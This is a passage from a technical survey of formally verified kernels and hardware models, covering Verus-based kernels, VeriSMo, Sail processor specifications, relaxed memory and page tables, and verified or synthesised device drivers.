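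### Rust, Verus and permissions

Nelson and colleagues wrote their first version of Hyperkernel in Rust and abandoned it. Rust gives every value one owner, and other code may borrow the value through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can write. This was awkward for a kernel, which has many entry points, because each had to establish its ownership of the memory it used. The researchers also found it hard to define the meaning of Rust precisely enough for a proof.

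Verus, first published in 2023, uses Rust's ownership rules to simplify verification. The Rust compiler's borrow checker already ensures that a mutable reference doesn't overlap with any other, so the solver doesn't have to consider overlaps. Chen and colleagues report that this reduces the complexity of the solver's queries by orders of magnitude.

A Verus program contains three kinds of function. Executable functions are ordinary Rust, and only they end up in the binary. Specification functions are pure mathematics and may refer to all addresses or all threads at once. Proof functions establish facts that the solver cannot find unaided. An executable function has a contract that links it to the others, as in this outline from Atmosphere:

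```
fn mmap(kernel, thread, range) -> result
    requires  old(kernel).total_wf()
    ensures   kernel.total_wf()
              syscall_mmap_spec(old(kernel), kernel, thread, range, result)
```

Here `total_wf` stands for all the kernel's invariants together, like `invs` in the seL4 proofs, and `old` refers to the state before the call.

Ownership alone doesn't suit a kernel, because structures such as doubly linked lists need several pointers to the same object. Rust programmers usually build these from "unsafe" code, which the compiler doesn't fully check. Verus instead pairs each raw pointer with a permission. The permission exists only in the proof, but the borrow checker treats it like any other value that nobody may copy. It also records what the memory contains. Code that uses the pointer has to present the matching permission:

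```
(p, perm) = allocate()
write(p, perm, 5)
free(p, perm)          // uses up the permission
read(p, perm)          // rejected: the permission is gone
```

The pointer p still exists after the call to free, as it would in C, but no code can use it because the program gave up its permission in that call. Logicians call such permissions linear because a program cannot duplicate them or use them again after giving them up.

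### Atmosphere

Atmosphere, the microkernel by Chen and colleagues, uses raw pointers throughout, much like a kernel written in C. Let A and A′ be the process's map from virtual addresses to pages before and after a call to mmap, and let new be the sequence of pages that the call hands out. In symbols, the main clauses of the mmap specification are then:

thread′(t) = thread(t),  for every thread t
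A′(v) = A(v),  for every address v outside the range
new[i] was free before the call,  for every i
A′(range[i]) = new[i],  for every i below the length of the range

Without the third clause, the kernel could hand out a page that another process was already using. Another clause requires each page in `new` to be mapped only once, because otherwise the kernel could map the same page at every address in the range.

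To meet this specification, the code must first find the process that owns the calling thread, but it has only a raw pointer to the thread. It takes the thread's permission from a central store, shows that the permission's address matches the pointer, and can then read the field that identifies the process.

The main idea in Atmosphere's design is this central store, which keeps all permissions in flat maps at the top level, one map for each type of object. "Every thread is well formed" is then a statement about a single map. The usual Rust style would store permissions in a hierarchy, with each object holding the permissions for the objects below it. A statement about all threads would then have to go through every container (a group of processes with a guaranteed share of memory and CPU cores) and every process to reach the threads. Because containers can be nested to any depth, proofs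 about them would need induction, which the flat maps avoid.

The tree of containers shows what this changes. Each container c has a proof-only field, path(c), that lists its ancestors from the root down. In a hierarchy, the natural rule is recursive: a child's path is its parent's path followed by the parent. With flat storage, the rule covers all ancestors directly:

path(path(c)[d]) = the first d entries of path(c),  for every container c and every d < length of path(c)

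If container b is inside container a, which is inside the root r, then path(b) is [r, a]. Taking d = 1 gives path(a) = [r], and d = 0 gives path(r) = []. The solver can check each instance separately, without recursion.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the kernel never leaks memory, which Rust doesn't guarantee. Each part of the kernel has a specification function that gives the set of pages that part uses. The proof shows that these sets don't overlap and that together they contain exactly the allocated pages.

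The simplifications limit what the kernel can do. Every kernel object, however small, takes up at least one 4,096-byte page. Unlike seL4, Atmosphere does not let a parent container take back individual resources from a child, so the parent has to terminate the child instead. Most importantly, Atmosphere has one big lock, so it runs on several cores but only one can execute a system call or handle an interrupt at a time. Some calls, such as terminating a container, take a long time and make the other cores wait.

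The lock doesn't remove all concurrency either. While the kernel changes a page table on one core, another core may be running the process and reading the same table. An ordinary contract describes only the state at the end of a call, so Chen and colleagues treat each write to the table as a separate step. They prove that a write to the upper levels leaves the address map unchanged, and that a write to the lowest level changes exactly one entry.

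The trusted parts include the Verus front end, Z3, the Rust compiler and Rust's core library. About 700 lines state mathematical facts that Verus lacks and that nobody has yet proved. Another 300 lines of trusted code update permissions and basic data types, with 1,900 lines of specifications. The kernel also contains 172 lines of assembly and around 3,000 lines of unverified Rust, which set up interrupts, the IOMMU and the processor's own tables. This unverified code is about half the size of the 6,000 verified lines, and it interacts most directly with the hardware. The boot loader and the processor's firmware are also trusted.

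### Page tables in NrOS and Asterinas

NrOS is an existing research kernel whose developers are verifying it one part at a time. By 2025 they had verified only the page table, according to Chen and colleagues. The verification goal is similar to Atmosphere's, but the NrOS proof follows Rust's usual style, in which each node of the page table's tree owns the nodes below it.

One of the hardest steps is proving that adding a mapping leaves all other addresses unchanged. This proof takes about 200 lines in NrOS, where it works through the tree level by level, and about 30 in Atmosphere, which uses flat storage. Verus also checks Atmosphere's whole page table more than three times as fast. Chen and colleagues made this comparison themselves, and different teams wrote the two programs, so flat storage may not explain the entire difference. Still, flat storage should make this particular step easier.

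CortenMM, presented at SOSP 2025, is a memory manager for Asterinas, a Linux-compatible kernel written in Rust. It handles the concurrency that Atmosphere avoids with its big lock. Linux records each address space in both a software structure and the page table, and has to keep the two consistent while several cores change them. CortenMM drops the separate software structure. Its developers used Verus to verify the basic page-table operations and the locking protocols that let several cores work on the page table at once.

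### VeriSMo and hostile hardware management

The kernels described so far run directly on the hardware. Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024), in *VeriSMo*, used Verus on software that runs above a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. Cloud providers offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider's hypervisor cannot read it. VeriSMo is a small security module for such machines on AMD processors. It runs inside the virtual machine with more privilege than the guest operating system, approves the memory pages that the guest may use, and protects encryption keys.

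The hypervisor still assigns memory, and it can interrupt VeriSMo at any instruction and change the state of the hardware, so a contract about the state before and after a function is of little use. Zhou and colleagues split the proof in two. The upper part uses an abstract model of the machine, including the processor's table of who owns each physical page. In this model, the hypervisor and the guest may perform any operation, but VeriSMo's operations must meet stated preconditions. The lower part proves that VeriSMo's code always meets them.

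Two theorems follow for memory private to VeriSMo:

- Confidentiality: if VeriSMo can read a secret at some physical location, anyone else who manages to read that location obtains only encrypted data.
- Integrity: if VeriSMo reads an address twice and both reads succeed, they return the same value, whatever the hypervisor and the guest did in between.

A read may also fail, so the hypervisor can still stop VeriSMo from working. The threat model allows this because the hypervisor can shut down the machine anyway.

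Protecting memory is not enough if VeriSMo's own code reveals a secret, for example by copying part of a key to a shared page. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues attach to each variable the set of values that a given outsider would consider possible. A variable is public if the set has one member, and secret if the set contains every value of the type. For an operation on a and b, the result gets this set:

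values(a op b) = {v op u : v ∈ values(a), u ∈ values(b)}

Memory that an outsider can read must hold only values that are public to that outsider. The code also must not compare secrets or use them as addresses, because its behaviour would then depend on them.

This supports a narrower claim than "no secret can leak". VeriSMo's only secrets are three kinds of key, which it passes only to a trusted cryptographic library. A trusted function can also declare a secret public where the design requires it. The rule for operations treats the operands a and b as unrelated, so subtracting a key from itself gives a result that counts as secret although it is always zero. This matters little in VeriSMo, which never calculates with its keys, but it would matter in a larger program that did.

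The proof also uncovered a vulnerability. A guest may ask VeriSMo to share one of its pages with the hypervisor and later to make the page private again. In between, a malicious hypervisor can remap the guest's address to the physical page that holds VeriSMo's secret key. When the guest asks for its page back, VeriSMo approves the new mapping and gives the guest access to the key. A lock against concurrent requests doesn't prevent this, because the hypervisor ignores it. Verification failed at the instruction that grants access, because the proof couldn't establish that the page was free of secrets. To fix this, VeriSMo must erase the page after approving the mapping and before giving the guest access. AMD's security module had the same flaw, which AMD fixed after Zhou and colleagues reported it in May 2023. Early versions of COCONUT, the module that replaced it, reused much of AMD's code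 and still contained the bug.

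## Formal models of processors and shared memory

Every kernel theorem described so far depends on a model of the hardware. The people who verified the kernel usually wrote that model, and it covers only what their proof needed. If a real processor can do something that the model rules out, the theorem doesn't apply to that processor. An instruction-set model describes what each instruction does to registers and memory on a single processor, while a memory model specifies which values a read may return when several processors share memory. Researchers now have large models of both kinds for mainstream processors, some derived from the vendors' specifications, but kernel proofs have so far used only parts of them.

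### What an instruction-set model contains

An instruction-set model is an interpreter for machine code. Its state consists of the registers and memory, and its main function fetches the bytes at the program counter, decodes them and executes the resulting instruction. Many current models use Sail, a language designed for writing them.

The RISC-V instruction addi, which adds a constant to a register, is a simple example. In RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, its definition begins with an encoding, which relates the instruction's 32 bits to a 12-bit constant imm, a source register rs1, a destination register rd and an operation. The execution rule then gives the effect:

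X(rd) = X(rs1) + sign_extend(imm)

Here X(n) is the content of register n, and sign_extend widens the constant to the size of a register.

Rules for privileged instructions have the same form but need more conditions. For example, the kernel uses sret to return to a user program. The rule for sret first checks the current privilege level. The instruction is illegal and causes an exception in user mode, or in supervisor mode if a particular control bit is set. Otherwise the processor changes its privilege level and jumps to the saved address. The separation between programs and the kernel depends on rules like this, so a kernel proof needs a model that includes privileged instructions.

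Tools generate an emulator and definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean from a single Sail specification. The definitions come in two forms. One assumes that each instruction runs without interruption and has exclusive access to memory. The other represents every memory access as a request that a separate memory model handles, so the same description of addi or sret can be used for one processor or several.

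### Arm, RISC-V and x86

Arm maintains its own machine-readable specification in a language called ASL. Arm uses ASL internally to test both chip designs and physical chips, according to *Towards Porting Operating Systems with Program Synthesis* (2022). A tool translates the ASL into Sail automatically. The Sail package's overview page, OCaml's *The Sail ISA specification language*, lists the translations for Armv8.5-A, Armv9.3-A and Armv9.4-A as complete specifications. The Armv8.5-A specification has 113,000 lines, compared with 14,000 for RISC-V, according to *Islaris* (Sammler, Hammond and colleagues, 2022).

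The RISC-V model was originally written by hand, and RISC-V International later adopted it as the official formal specification. It covers all three privilege levels, several page-table formats and the mechanism machine mode uses to restrict access to physical memory. The emulator generated from the model can boot Linux, FreeBSD and seL4. For at least one extension, RISC-V International has required support in the Sail model before freezing the specification, which helps keep the model consistent with the written standard.

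Researchers outside the vendors wrote the main public models of x86. Shilpi Goel, Warren Hunt and Matt Kaufmann modelled a substantial part of the instruction set in the theorem prover ACL2, and a tool translated their model into Sail. The Sail overview describes the x86 models as core user-mode fragments. Another model, written in the K framework for defining languages, also covers only user-level instructions. *SafeJIT* (2026) used an independent Sail model based on Intel's manual and the behaviour of real hardware. Kernel proofs also need privilege levels and page tables, which user-mode models leave out. This is one reason projects such as CertiKOS wrote their own x86 models.

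None of these models specifies how long an instruction takes. For example, the RISC-V extension Zkt requires that the running time of certain instructions not depend on their data, but it has no effect on the Sail model. Devices also need separate models.

### One litmus test under four memory models

A litmus test is a very small program whose possible results reveal how processors may reorder memory accesses. The best-known example passes a message. One processor writes some data and then sets a flag to announce it. The other reads the flag and then the data. Both locations start at 0:

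```
processor 1            processor 2
a: data = 1            c: r1 = flag
b: flag = 1            d: r2 = data
```

The programmer wants r1 = 1 to guarantee r2 = 1. The odd outcome is r1 = 1 and r2 = 0, where the second processor reads the flag as set but gets old data.

Under sequential consistency, all accesses take effect one at a time, in an order that respects each processor's program. There are six such orders. The order a, b, c, d gives r1 = r2 = 1, and c, d, a, b gives r1 = r2 = 0. The other four give r1 = 0 and r2 = 1. The odd outcome would require all of the following:

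a before b (program order);  b before c (c read 1);  c before d (program order);  d before a (d read 0)

These form a cycle, so no order satisfies them.

The x86-TSO (total store order) model gives each processor a queue of writes that have not yet reached memory. Writes leave the queue in the order they entered, so if a processor writes data and then sets a flag, the data reaches memory first. Reads also take effect in program order, so another processor that sees the flag set and then reads the data gets the new value. However, a read may take effect before an earlier write to a different location, because the write can still be in the queue. If two processors each change their own flag from 0 to 1 and then read the other's, both can read 0. An mfence instruction between the write and the read on each processor prevents this.

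Arm and RISC-V allow the odd outcome because they permit out-of-order execution except where dependencies, barriers or other synchronisation prevent it (Liu, Hammond and colleagues, 2026, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming on Relaxed Hardware Architectures*). The outcome can occur if either processor 1 writes the flag first or processor 2 reads the data first, so a barrier on only one side does not rule it out. *Rigorous Architectural Modelling for Production Multiprocessors*, a set of slides by Flur, Gray and colleagues, shows that this test is still not sequentially consistent with Arm's DMB barrier between the writes and nothing between the reads.

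| Model | r1 = 1, r2 = 0 | What forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential consistency | forbidden | program order |
| x86-TSO | forbidden | ordered writes and ordered reads |
| Arm | allowed | DMB between the writes and DMB between the reads |
| RISC-V | allowed | fence w,w between the writes and fence r,r between the reads |

On Arm, writing the flag with a "store-release" and reading it with a "load-acquire" also works. Testing the flag with an ordinary if statement before reading the data is not enough, because the processor can guess the result of the test and read the data early.

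The same kind of prediction can break a ticket lock like the one in CertiKOS. *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware* (Tao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) analyses a lock of this design that protects a counter for numbering virtual machines. While processor 1 holds the lock, processor 2 predicts that its waiting loop is about to end and reads the counter. Processor 1 then updates the counter and releases the lock. When processor 2 checks the loop condition, the prediction turns out to be correct, so it keeps the old value. Two virtual machines receive the same number, although the code is correct under sequential consistency. Linux's version of the lock uses load-acquire and store-release instructions, which prevent the early read.

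### Page tables under relaxed memory

In the litmus test, an address always refers to the same memory. A kernel can change that by editing a page table, which the hardware reads automatically. Simner, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) modelled the resulting behaviour for Arm in *Relaxed virtual memory in Armv8-A (extended version)*. They note that a single load can require reading 40 or more page-table entries to translate the addresses of the instruction and its data.

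A processor may translate any address at any time, for example to prefetch data, and keep the result in its TLB. A cached entry can therefore be arbitrarily old. But Arm forbids the TLB from caching an entry marked invalid. If a kernel adds a mapping where none existed, it needs barriers to make the new entry visible, but it doesn't have to flush anything. To remove or change a valid mapping, it must also flush the TLB. In many cases, replacing one page with another takes a fixed sequence, known as break-before-make:

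1. Write an invalid entry.
2. Execute a DSB barrier, so that every processor's translations can see the change.
3. Order all relevant processors to flush the old translation.
4. Execute another DSB to wait for the flush to finish.
5. Write the new entry, with further synchronisation to make it visible.

Tao and colleagues show what can happen without the first barrier. Processor 1 clears a page table entry and then flushes the TLB, but the flush takes effect before the write does. Between the two, processor 2 looks up the address, finds the old entry still in memory and caches it again. Processor 2 can then keep using the page after the kernel has given it to another process. A model with sequentially consistent memory cannot reveal this bug, even if it includes a TLB.

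A kernel that skips break-before-make may get a mixture of the old and new page-table entries, and Arm's rules then guarantee very little. This makes hypervisors hard to specify, because a guest can break the rule deliberately and the damage must stay within that guest. Simner and colleagues discuss how to set that limit, but their executable model only detects the violation and doesn't describe the behaviour that follows.

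Simner and colleagues illustrate the design with 119 litmus tests, some taken from Google's pKVM hypervisor. They also prove that their model reduces to the earlier Arm memory model when the page tables never change and no two virtual addresses lead to the same physical one. Proofs about ordinary applications can therefore ignore page tables under those conditions, but kernel proofs usually can't. According to Simner and colleagues, previous proofs of kernels and hypervisors, including those of seL4 and CertiKOS, all made major simplifying assumptions in this area.

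### Exceptions, interrupts and instruction fetch

According to architecture manuals, most exceptions are "precise", meaning roughly that they appear to happen between two instructions. That definition dates from the IBM System/360 and assumes that instructions run in order. Simner, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed exception semantics for Arm-A (extended version)*, investigated what "precise" means on a processor that reorders instructions.

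One of their tests extends the message-passing example. The writer has its DMB barrier, and the reader makes a system call between reading the flag and reading the data. The odd outcome is still allowed, and it appeared on an ODROID-N2+ but not on the three Raspberry Pi models they tested. So entering the kernel doesn't order a program's memory accesses, and kernel code that assumes otherwise may work on one chip and fail on another. Arm does ensure that an exception never begins speculatively, apart from a rarely implemented option.

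Their model covers the main uses of precise exceptions, but they note that there is still no satisfactory general definition of "precise" for such processors. The model also leaves out imprecise exceptions and most of Arm's interrupt controller, whose specification runs to 950 pages. The interrupt controller matters for Linux, which uses interrupts between processors for low-overhead synchronisation in RCU, its mechanism for reading shared data without locks.

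Instruction fetch poses a similar problem to address translation. When a kernel loads a program, it writes the instructions as data, and a processor may keep fetching the old bytes unless the kernel synchronises instruction fetches with those writes. The Cambridge group has modelled instruction fetch separately, but its 2022 work on virtual memory does not cover how instruction fetch and address translation interact.

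Several projects are now combining instruction-set models with memory models. *ArchSem* (Pérami, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for this in Rocq, and the REMS page on ArchSem lists versions for Arm, RISC-V and x86. AxSL, a logic for proofs about programs on processors with relaxed memory, uses an earlier version of the framework. But a proof about a hypervisor written in Rust would also need models of Rust, the compiler's intermediate language and the linker. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) describes combining all these models as active research, and notes that many of the individual pieces each took a large group several years.

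### Proofs about machine code with Islaris

A complete model is hard to use in a proof, even for one processor. The Arm instruction "add sp, sp, 64" adds 64 to the stack pointer. Some handwritten models define it in one line, but Sammler and colleagues found that the Sail definition takes 146 lines across nine functions. Those lines also handle subtraction, arithmetic flags and the choice between several stack pointers, one for each privilege level. In the Rocq version of the Arm model, expanding a simple definition could take unreasonably long or never finish.

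Their system, Islaris, removes the irrelevant parts before the proof begins. The user supplies the machine code along with facts about the processor's configuration, for example that the code runs at the hypervisor's privilege level with its own stack pointer. A tool called Isla executes the Sail definition symbolically and uses an SMT solver to discard every branch that these facts rule out. For the add instruction, this leaves:

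SP_EL2′ = SP_EL2 + 64;  PC′ = PC + 4

SP_EL2 is the hypervisor's stack pointer and PC is the program counter. The user must prove that any facts they supply hold whenever the instruction runs. Without such facts, Isla produces five cases, because the code might be using any of several stack pointers.

The simplified instructions then go to Rocq, where the user proves that they meet the specification, with a good deal of automation. For a compiled function that copies bytes in a loop, the user supplied the loop invariant, a few hints about array indices and some reasoning about lists. Islaris automated the rest of the reasoning about registers and memory, which took 9 seconds. Sammler and colleagues also verified part of pKVM's exception handler, and a program that installs an exception handler and then calls it from a lower privilege level.

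Isla and the SMT solver belong to the trusted computing base. For RISC-V, Islaris can check Isla's output against the Sail model in Rocq, but the Arm model's size makes this difficult. Islaris also assumes a single thread and turns address translation off, so it is best suited to short, critical pieces of code, such as the entry to an exception handler.

### Carrying a proof from sequential consistency to Arm

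Verifying a whole multiprocessor kernel directly on Arm's memory model would be much harder than verifying it under sequential consistency. Tao and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which the easier proof is enough. They applied their framework, VRM, to SeKVM, a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. SeKVM moves the security-critical work into a small core, KCore, and treats the rest of KVM as untrusted. An earlier proof that SeKVM protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines assumed sequential consistency.

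VRM requires six conditions:

- Outside locks and page-table code, the kernel synchronises every access to shared memory.
- Barriers keep accesses inside a critical section from moving out of it.
- If processors share the kernel's own page table, the kernel only fills empty entries and never changes existing ones.
- However the hardware reorders a group of writes to a shared page table, a translation gives the old result, the final result or a page fault.
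- When the kernel removes or changes a mapping, it executes a barrier and then flushes the TLB.
- User programs cannot write to kernel memory, and the kernel either doesn't read theirs or has a proof that holds whatever it finds there.

If a kernel P satisfies these conditions, then:

observable behaviours of P on Arm  ⊆  observable behaviours of P under sequential consistency

User programs may still behave differently on Arm, since nothing stops them from containing data races.

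The argument reuses the pull and push operations from CertiKOS, which mark the start and end of each critical section. VRM ties each operation to a barrier so that memory accesses cannot move across it. For any execution on Arm, Tao and colleagues keep each processor's program order and place one access before another from a different processor if the first one's push precedes the second one's pull. Any sequence that respects these constraints is a sequentially consistent execution with the same result.

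KCore's function for adding a mapping illustrates the fourth condition. The function may need several writes to create new page-table nodes and link them into the tree. If only some of those writes are visible, a translation reaches an empty entry and causes a page fault, so it can't reach a wrong page. A kernel that unlinks a node and then fills an entry inside it breaks the condition. The hardware may make the second write visible first, and another processor can then reach the new page through the old link.

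The proof that SeKVM meets the conditions takes 3,800 lines of Rocq and the proof of the general theorem takes 3,400, compared with 34,200 for the security proof under sequential consistency. Tao and colleagues didn't have to change SeKVM or its existing proof. This is good evidence that the conditions suit carefully locked code. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a correct kernel that relies on deliberate data races may fail them. The locks also need a direct proof on the Arm model, because assuming sequential consistency there would be circular. Simner and colleagues still include SeKVM's proof among those with major simplifying assumptions, because no well-validated model of relaxed virtual memory existed at the time.

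### How researchers check the models

A model can be wrong in two ways. If it forbids something that a chip does, a theorem based on it may be false for that chip. If it allows something that no chip does, the theorem still holds, but the proof may be harder than necessary or may fail. Litmus tests on chips can expose only the first kind of error. RISC-V International reports that researchers ran a library of about 7,000 litmus tests on a multicore SiFive board and saw only sequentially consistent behaviour. This result doesn't make the weaker RISC-V model wrong, since later chips may reorder more. Only the architects can decide what future chips may do, so Simner and colleagues relied mainly on discussions with Arm, whose chief architect co-wrote the virtual memory paper.

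Developers usually validate instruction-set models by comparing executions. Arm's internal validation suite provides tests for the translated Arm model. For RISC-V, TestRIG feeds random instruction streams to the Sail emulator and Spike, a separately written simulator, and compares the results. The Sail emulator records which branches of the specification the tests reach. Such tests can miss errors, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof about xv6 uncovered a Sail bug.

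The same specifications can also be used to check hardware designs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) brings a Sail specification into chip designers' model-checking tools, which the standard Sail tools had not supported. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) presents a single RISC-V model intended for proofs about both compilers and processors. The model closely follows the official Sail specification but has not yet been proved to agree with it.

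## Specifying devices and checking device drivers

Processor models define what a load or store instruction does, but not what happens when the address belongs to a device such as a network card. The driver is the code that operates the device. It receives requests from the kernel, such as "send this packet", and carries them out by reading and writing the device's registers. *High-Fidelity Specification of Real-World Devices* (Murphy, Rizaldi et al., 2025) cites a study of Linux driver bugs that attributes 38% of them to incorrect operation of the device. Misuse of the kernel interface and concurrency errors together account for another 39%, and the rest are ordinary coding errors. The kernel and device interfaces need separate specifications, and most tools check only one.

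### A serial port as a state machine

A device model is a state machine that runs alongside the processor, so the next step may come from either. Ryzhyk, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *User-Guided Device Driver Synthesis*, use the sending half of a simple serial port, or UART, as their example. It has a data register, a command register and a status register, all accessible to the driver, and one rule of its own:

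when command = 1:  either send data and set status = 0, or fail and set status = 1;  then set command = 0

The model omits the circuits that put bits on the wire because they are not visible to software. It also does not specify whether a transmission succeeds, so a correct driver has to handle both outcomes. The table follows one request to send a character and omits failed transmissions. The state names are descriptive labels.

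| State | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| Idle | kernel requests a character → Requested |
| Requested | driver writes data → Loaded; driver writes command → Premature |
| Loaded | driver writes command → Sending |
| Premature | driver writes data → Sending; device sends the old data → Error |
| Sending | device sends the right character → Done |
| Done | driver reports completion → Idle |

A driver that writes the command before the data may still work if it writes the data before the device reacts, so tests on a slow device could miss the bug every time.

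In a model of the receiving half, a read of the receive register also changes the queue q of waiting characters:

result = first(q);  q′ = q without its first element

A compiler that removed a seemingly redundant read from a device would change what the driver receives. Writes can also be unusual. Murphy and colleagues specify a controller for I2C, a two-wire bus that connects chips inside a computer. The driver clears a flag in the controller's interrupt register by writing 1 to that bit, not 0.

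An interrupt adds a step in which the device invokes the driver's handler. In the serial port model, this takes one extra line after each transmission. DMA is harder to model because the device's steps also change main memory. A network card typically works through a ring of descriptors, each containing the address and length of a packet and some flags. The model must specify which fields the card may change and when.

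### Data sheets, existing drivers and circuit designs

Device models are usually based on the manufacturer's data sheet. The data sheet for one Realtek Ethernet controller explains that setting bit 13 of a certain register sends a packet, whose size is in bits 0 to 12 and whose address is in another register. This description is precise enough to formalise, but Ryzhyk, Chubb and colleagues warn in *Automatic Device Driver Synthesis with Termite* (2009) that data sheets are rarely checked adequately and tend to be incomplete and inaccurate. The data sheet for a USB-to-Ethernet adapter they worked on didn't fully describe how to initialise or configure the device. Programmers can also misinterpret data sheets, even complete ones, and in The Register's *Intel teaches machines to build own device drivers* (2011), an Intel researcher blames many driver bugs on this.

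Ryzhyk and colleagues took the missing information for the USB adapter from the existing Linux driver. A well-tested driver is less likely to be wrong than a data sheet, but any error in the driver carries over to the model. The model also contains only the command sequences that the driver's author used.

A standard alone doesn't establish how a device behaves, because some devices depart from it. Slides from the seL4 Summit (2024) compare an ordinary I2C read with a read from the AS5011, a magnetic sensor. In the ordinary read, the bytes after the address are data, but with the AS5011 the first of them is a register number. Humbel and colleagues (2021) point out that misconfiguring a voltage regulator over I2C can permanently damage hardware.

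The most accurate source for a device specification is the circuit design, usually written in a hardware language such as Verilog. Manufacturers generally keep these designs secret, so Murphy and colleagues worked with an open-source I2C controller. Their specification consists of three functions in the theorem prover HOL4. One describes how the device's internal logic changes in each clock cycle, and the other two describe reads and writes by software. The specification represents outside input as an unlimited supply of arbitrary numbers, so it allows anything that other chips on the bus might do.

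A chain of proofs connects this specification to the circuit. Murphy and colleagues write a second version in HOL4 that follows the Verilog closely, and prove by hand that it behaves like the specification. A tool translates that version into Verilog and proves the translation correct. A standard hardware checker then compares the result with the original design. By October 2025 they had completed the chain for the part of the controller that decodes register addresses, but not for its core logic. Scripts generate the address decoding in the same way for every device in this family, so Murphy and colleagues expect to reuse most of that proof.

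The I2C specification has 1,414 lines, compared with 713 for the C driver and 5,993 for the Verilog. Anyone verifying a driver against the specification would therefore still have a lot to read, but would no longer have to trust a data sheet. Murphy and colleagues have not yet verified a driver this way.

### Driver synthesis as a game

With formal models of the device and the kernel interface, developers can use a program to search for a driver instead of writing one by hand. Termite does this by treating the problem as a game in which the driver plays against the device and the kernel together. The driver wins if it never reaches an error and completes every request, whatever permitted steps its opponent takes.

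Termite finds a winning strategy by working backwards. For the serial port, it begins with Idle as the only member of a set Win and repeatedly adds any state s that meets two conditions:

every step the device or kernel can take from s leads into Win;
some driver step from s leads into Win, or the device is bound to take a step eventually

This adds Done, then Sending, Loaded and Requested. Premature is never added, because the device may send the old data. The resulting strategy is to write the data, write the command, wait, and report completion. The driver is also required to return to Idle after each request. Without this requirement, a driver that did nothing would win, because it would never make a mistake.

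Slides by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind Termite, show a less obvious case. A driver has to change a clock from 9:59:59 to 19:30:00 by writing the hours, minutes and seconds separately. If the clock ticks just after the driver writes the hours, it goes from 19:59:59 to 20:00:00, and writing the minutes and seconds then gives 20:30:00, an hour too late. The winning strategy stops the clock before the first write and restarts it after the last.

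The first version of Termite takes separate descriptions of the device and the operating system, so device makers and kernel developers can each write the part they know. Both descriptions refer to a shared list of events, such as "packet sent". The operating system's description requires that event to occur before the driver reports completion, and the device's description defines which register writes cause it. Ryzhyk and colleagues generated Linux drivers for an SD card controller and the USB-to-Ethernet adapter, and both performed about as well as the existing drivers. They then spent about six hours describing the FreeBSD interfaces and reused the SD controller's description to generate a FreeBSD driver.

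The team still had to write some code by hand. The USB adapter requires an extra header on each packet, which Termite could not describe, so they supplied 110 lines of C. They also wrote a wrapper that limited the driver to one call at a time, since the generated code was single-threaded. The quality of the generated code was a bigger problem: the SD driver had 4,667 lines, compared with 1,174 in the Linux version, and was too badly structured for programmers to maintain.

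The 2014 version, Termite-2, lets the programmer write any part of the driver and ask the tool to fill in the rest. If the programmer writes all of it, the driver has no choices left in the game, so solving the game amounts to verifying the driver. Ryzhyk and colleagues produced eight drivers with Termite-2, for devices including a webcam, serial ports and an IDE disk controller. The tool generated 60% to 90% of the code.

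That percentage excludes a good deal of work. Termite-2 cannot handle DMA queues, so the disk driver includes 36 handwritten lines for them. Programmers also had to write most of the interrupt handling and the code that registers a driver with the operating system. Termite-2 assumes that the driver can see the device's entire internal state, so for the serial port it generates code that waits on a variable inside the model. The user has to replace that code with a loop that reads the command register, and the tool then checks the result.

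Each set of models took about a week to develop, including time spent studying documentation. Producing a driver from the first version then took several hours, three-quarters of which went on debugging the models. For the eight devices, the two models together are roughly 4 to 13 times as long as the code Termite-2 generated from them, although parts of the operating system model can be reused for similar devices. Synthesis thus moves most of the effort, and most of the opportunities for error, into the specification. Trustworthy Systems now lists *Termite* among its old projects.

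### Drivers proved against a device model

The alternative is to write the driver first and then prove it correct. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka et al., 2025), the first such proof for a non-trivial device covered a simplified hard disk driver in the German Verisoft project. Verisoft's restricted version of C couldn't access device registers directly, so the researchers wrote the driver in assembly language.

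Drivers inside a kernel must also handle interrupts. Like seL4, CertiKOS at first kept interrupt handlers from interrupting other kernel code. In *Toward Compositional Verification of Interruptible OS Kernels and Device Drivers*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016) added a formal model of interrupts and a general device model that can be specialized for particular hardware. They verified drivers for a serial port and an interrupt controller, and described the result as the first verified interruptible operating system with device drivers. The proofs extend down to assembly, as in the rest of CertiKOS, but every new driver needs a handwritten Rocq proof.

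Zhao and colleagues aim to make driver proofs easy enough to repeat for each new device. Their drivers are single-threaded and run as ordinary programs on LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4. This design rules out concurrency bugs within drivers, which account for 19% of Linux driver bugs according to a study they cite. They write the drivers in Pancake, a language simpler than C. It has no type system or dynamic memory allocation, and its definition takes a few hundred lines of HOL4. Pancake treats reads and writes of device registers as visible events, and its compiler comes with a proof that the machine code produces the same events as the source.

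Their main example is a driver for a 1 Gb/s Ethernet controller found in several NXP processors. The device model gives each register access a contract. In outline, the contract for one of the controller's interrupt registers is:

write(v):  requires v = IRQ_MASK and a valid device state;  afterwards the state is still valid
read():  returns some r with 0 ≤ r < 2³²

The driver may write only one particular constant and must work correctly for any 32-bit value it reads. A second model covers the queues that the driver shares with the rest of LionsOS. For example, after handing over packets, the driver must signal the operating system if and only if the system requested a signal and the queue has changed. A missing signal could leave the network software asleep.

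A translator converts the annotated driver into the input language of Viper, a verification tool that uses an SMT solver. The proof shows that the driver uses only the permitted registers, follows both sets of rules and loses no packet addresses or lengths. It also shows that the sending and receiving code each use only their own data. The driver never accesses the contents of the packets, so it can't corrupt or reveal them.

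| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Original C driver | 351 |
| Pancake driver | 411 |
| Annotations in the driver | 558 |
| Device model | 391 |
| Model of the operating system interface | 298 |

A team member with no previous verification experience ported and verified the driver in about three months. The complete check takes 20 minutes on a laptop, and the driver uses about 10% more processor time than the C version. This is good evidence that a systems programmer can verify a fast driver for a real device, but one driver is little evidence of how much work devices with more complicated protocols would take.

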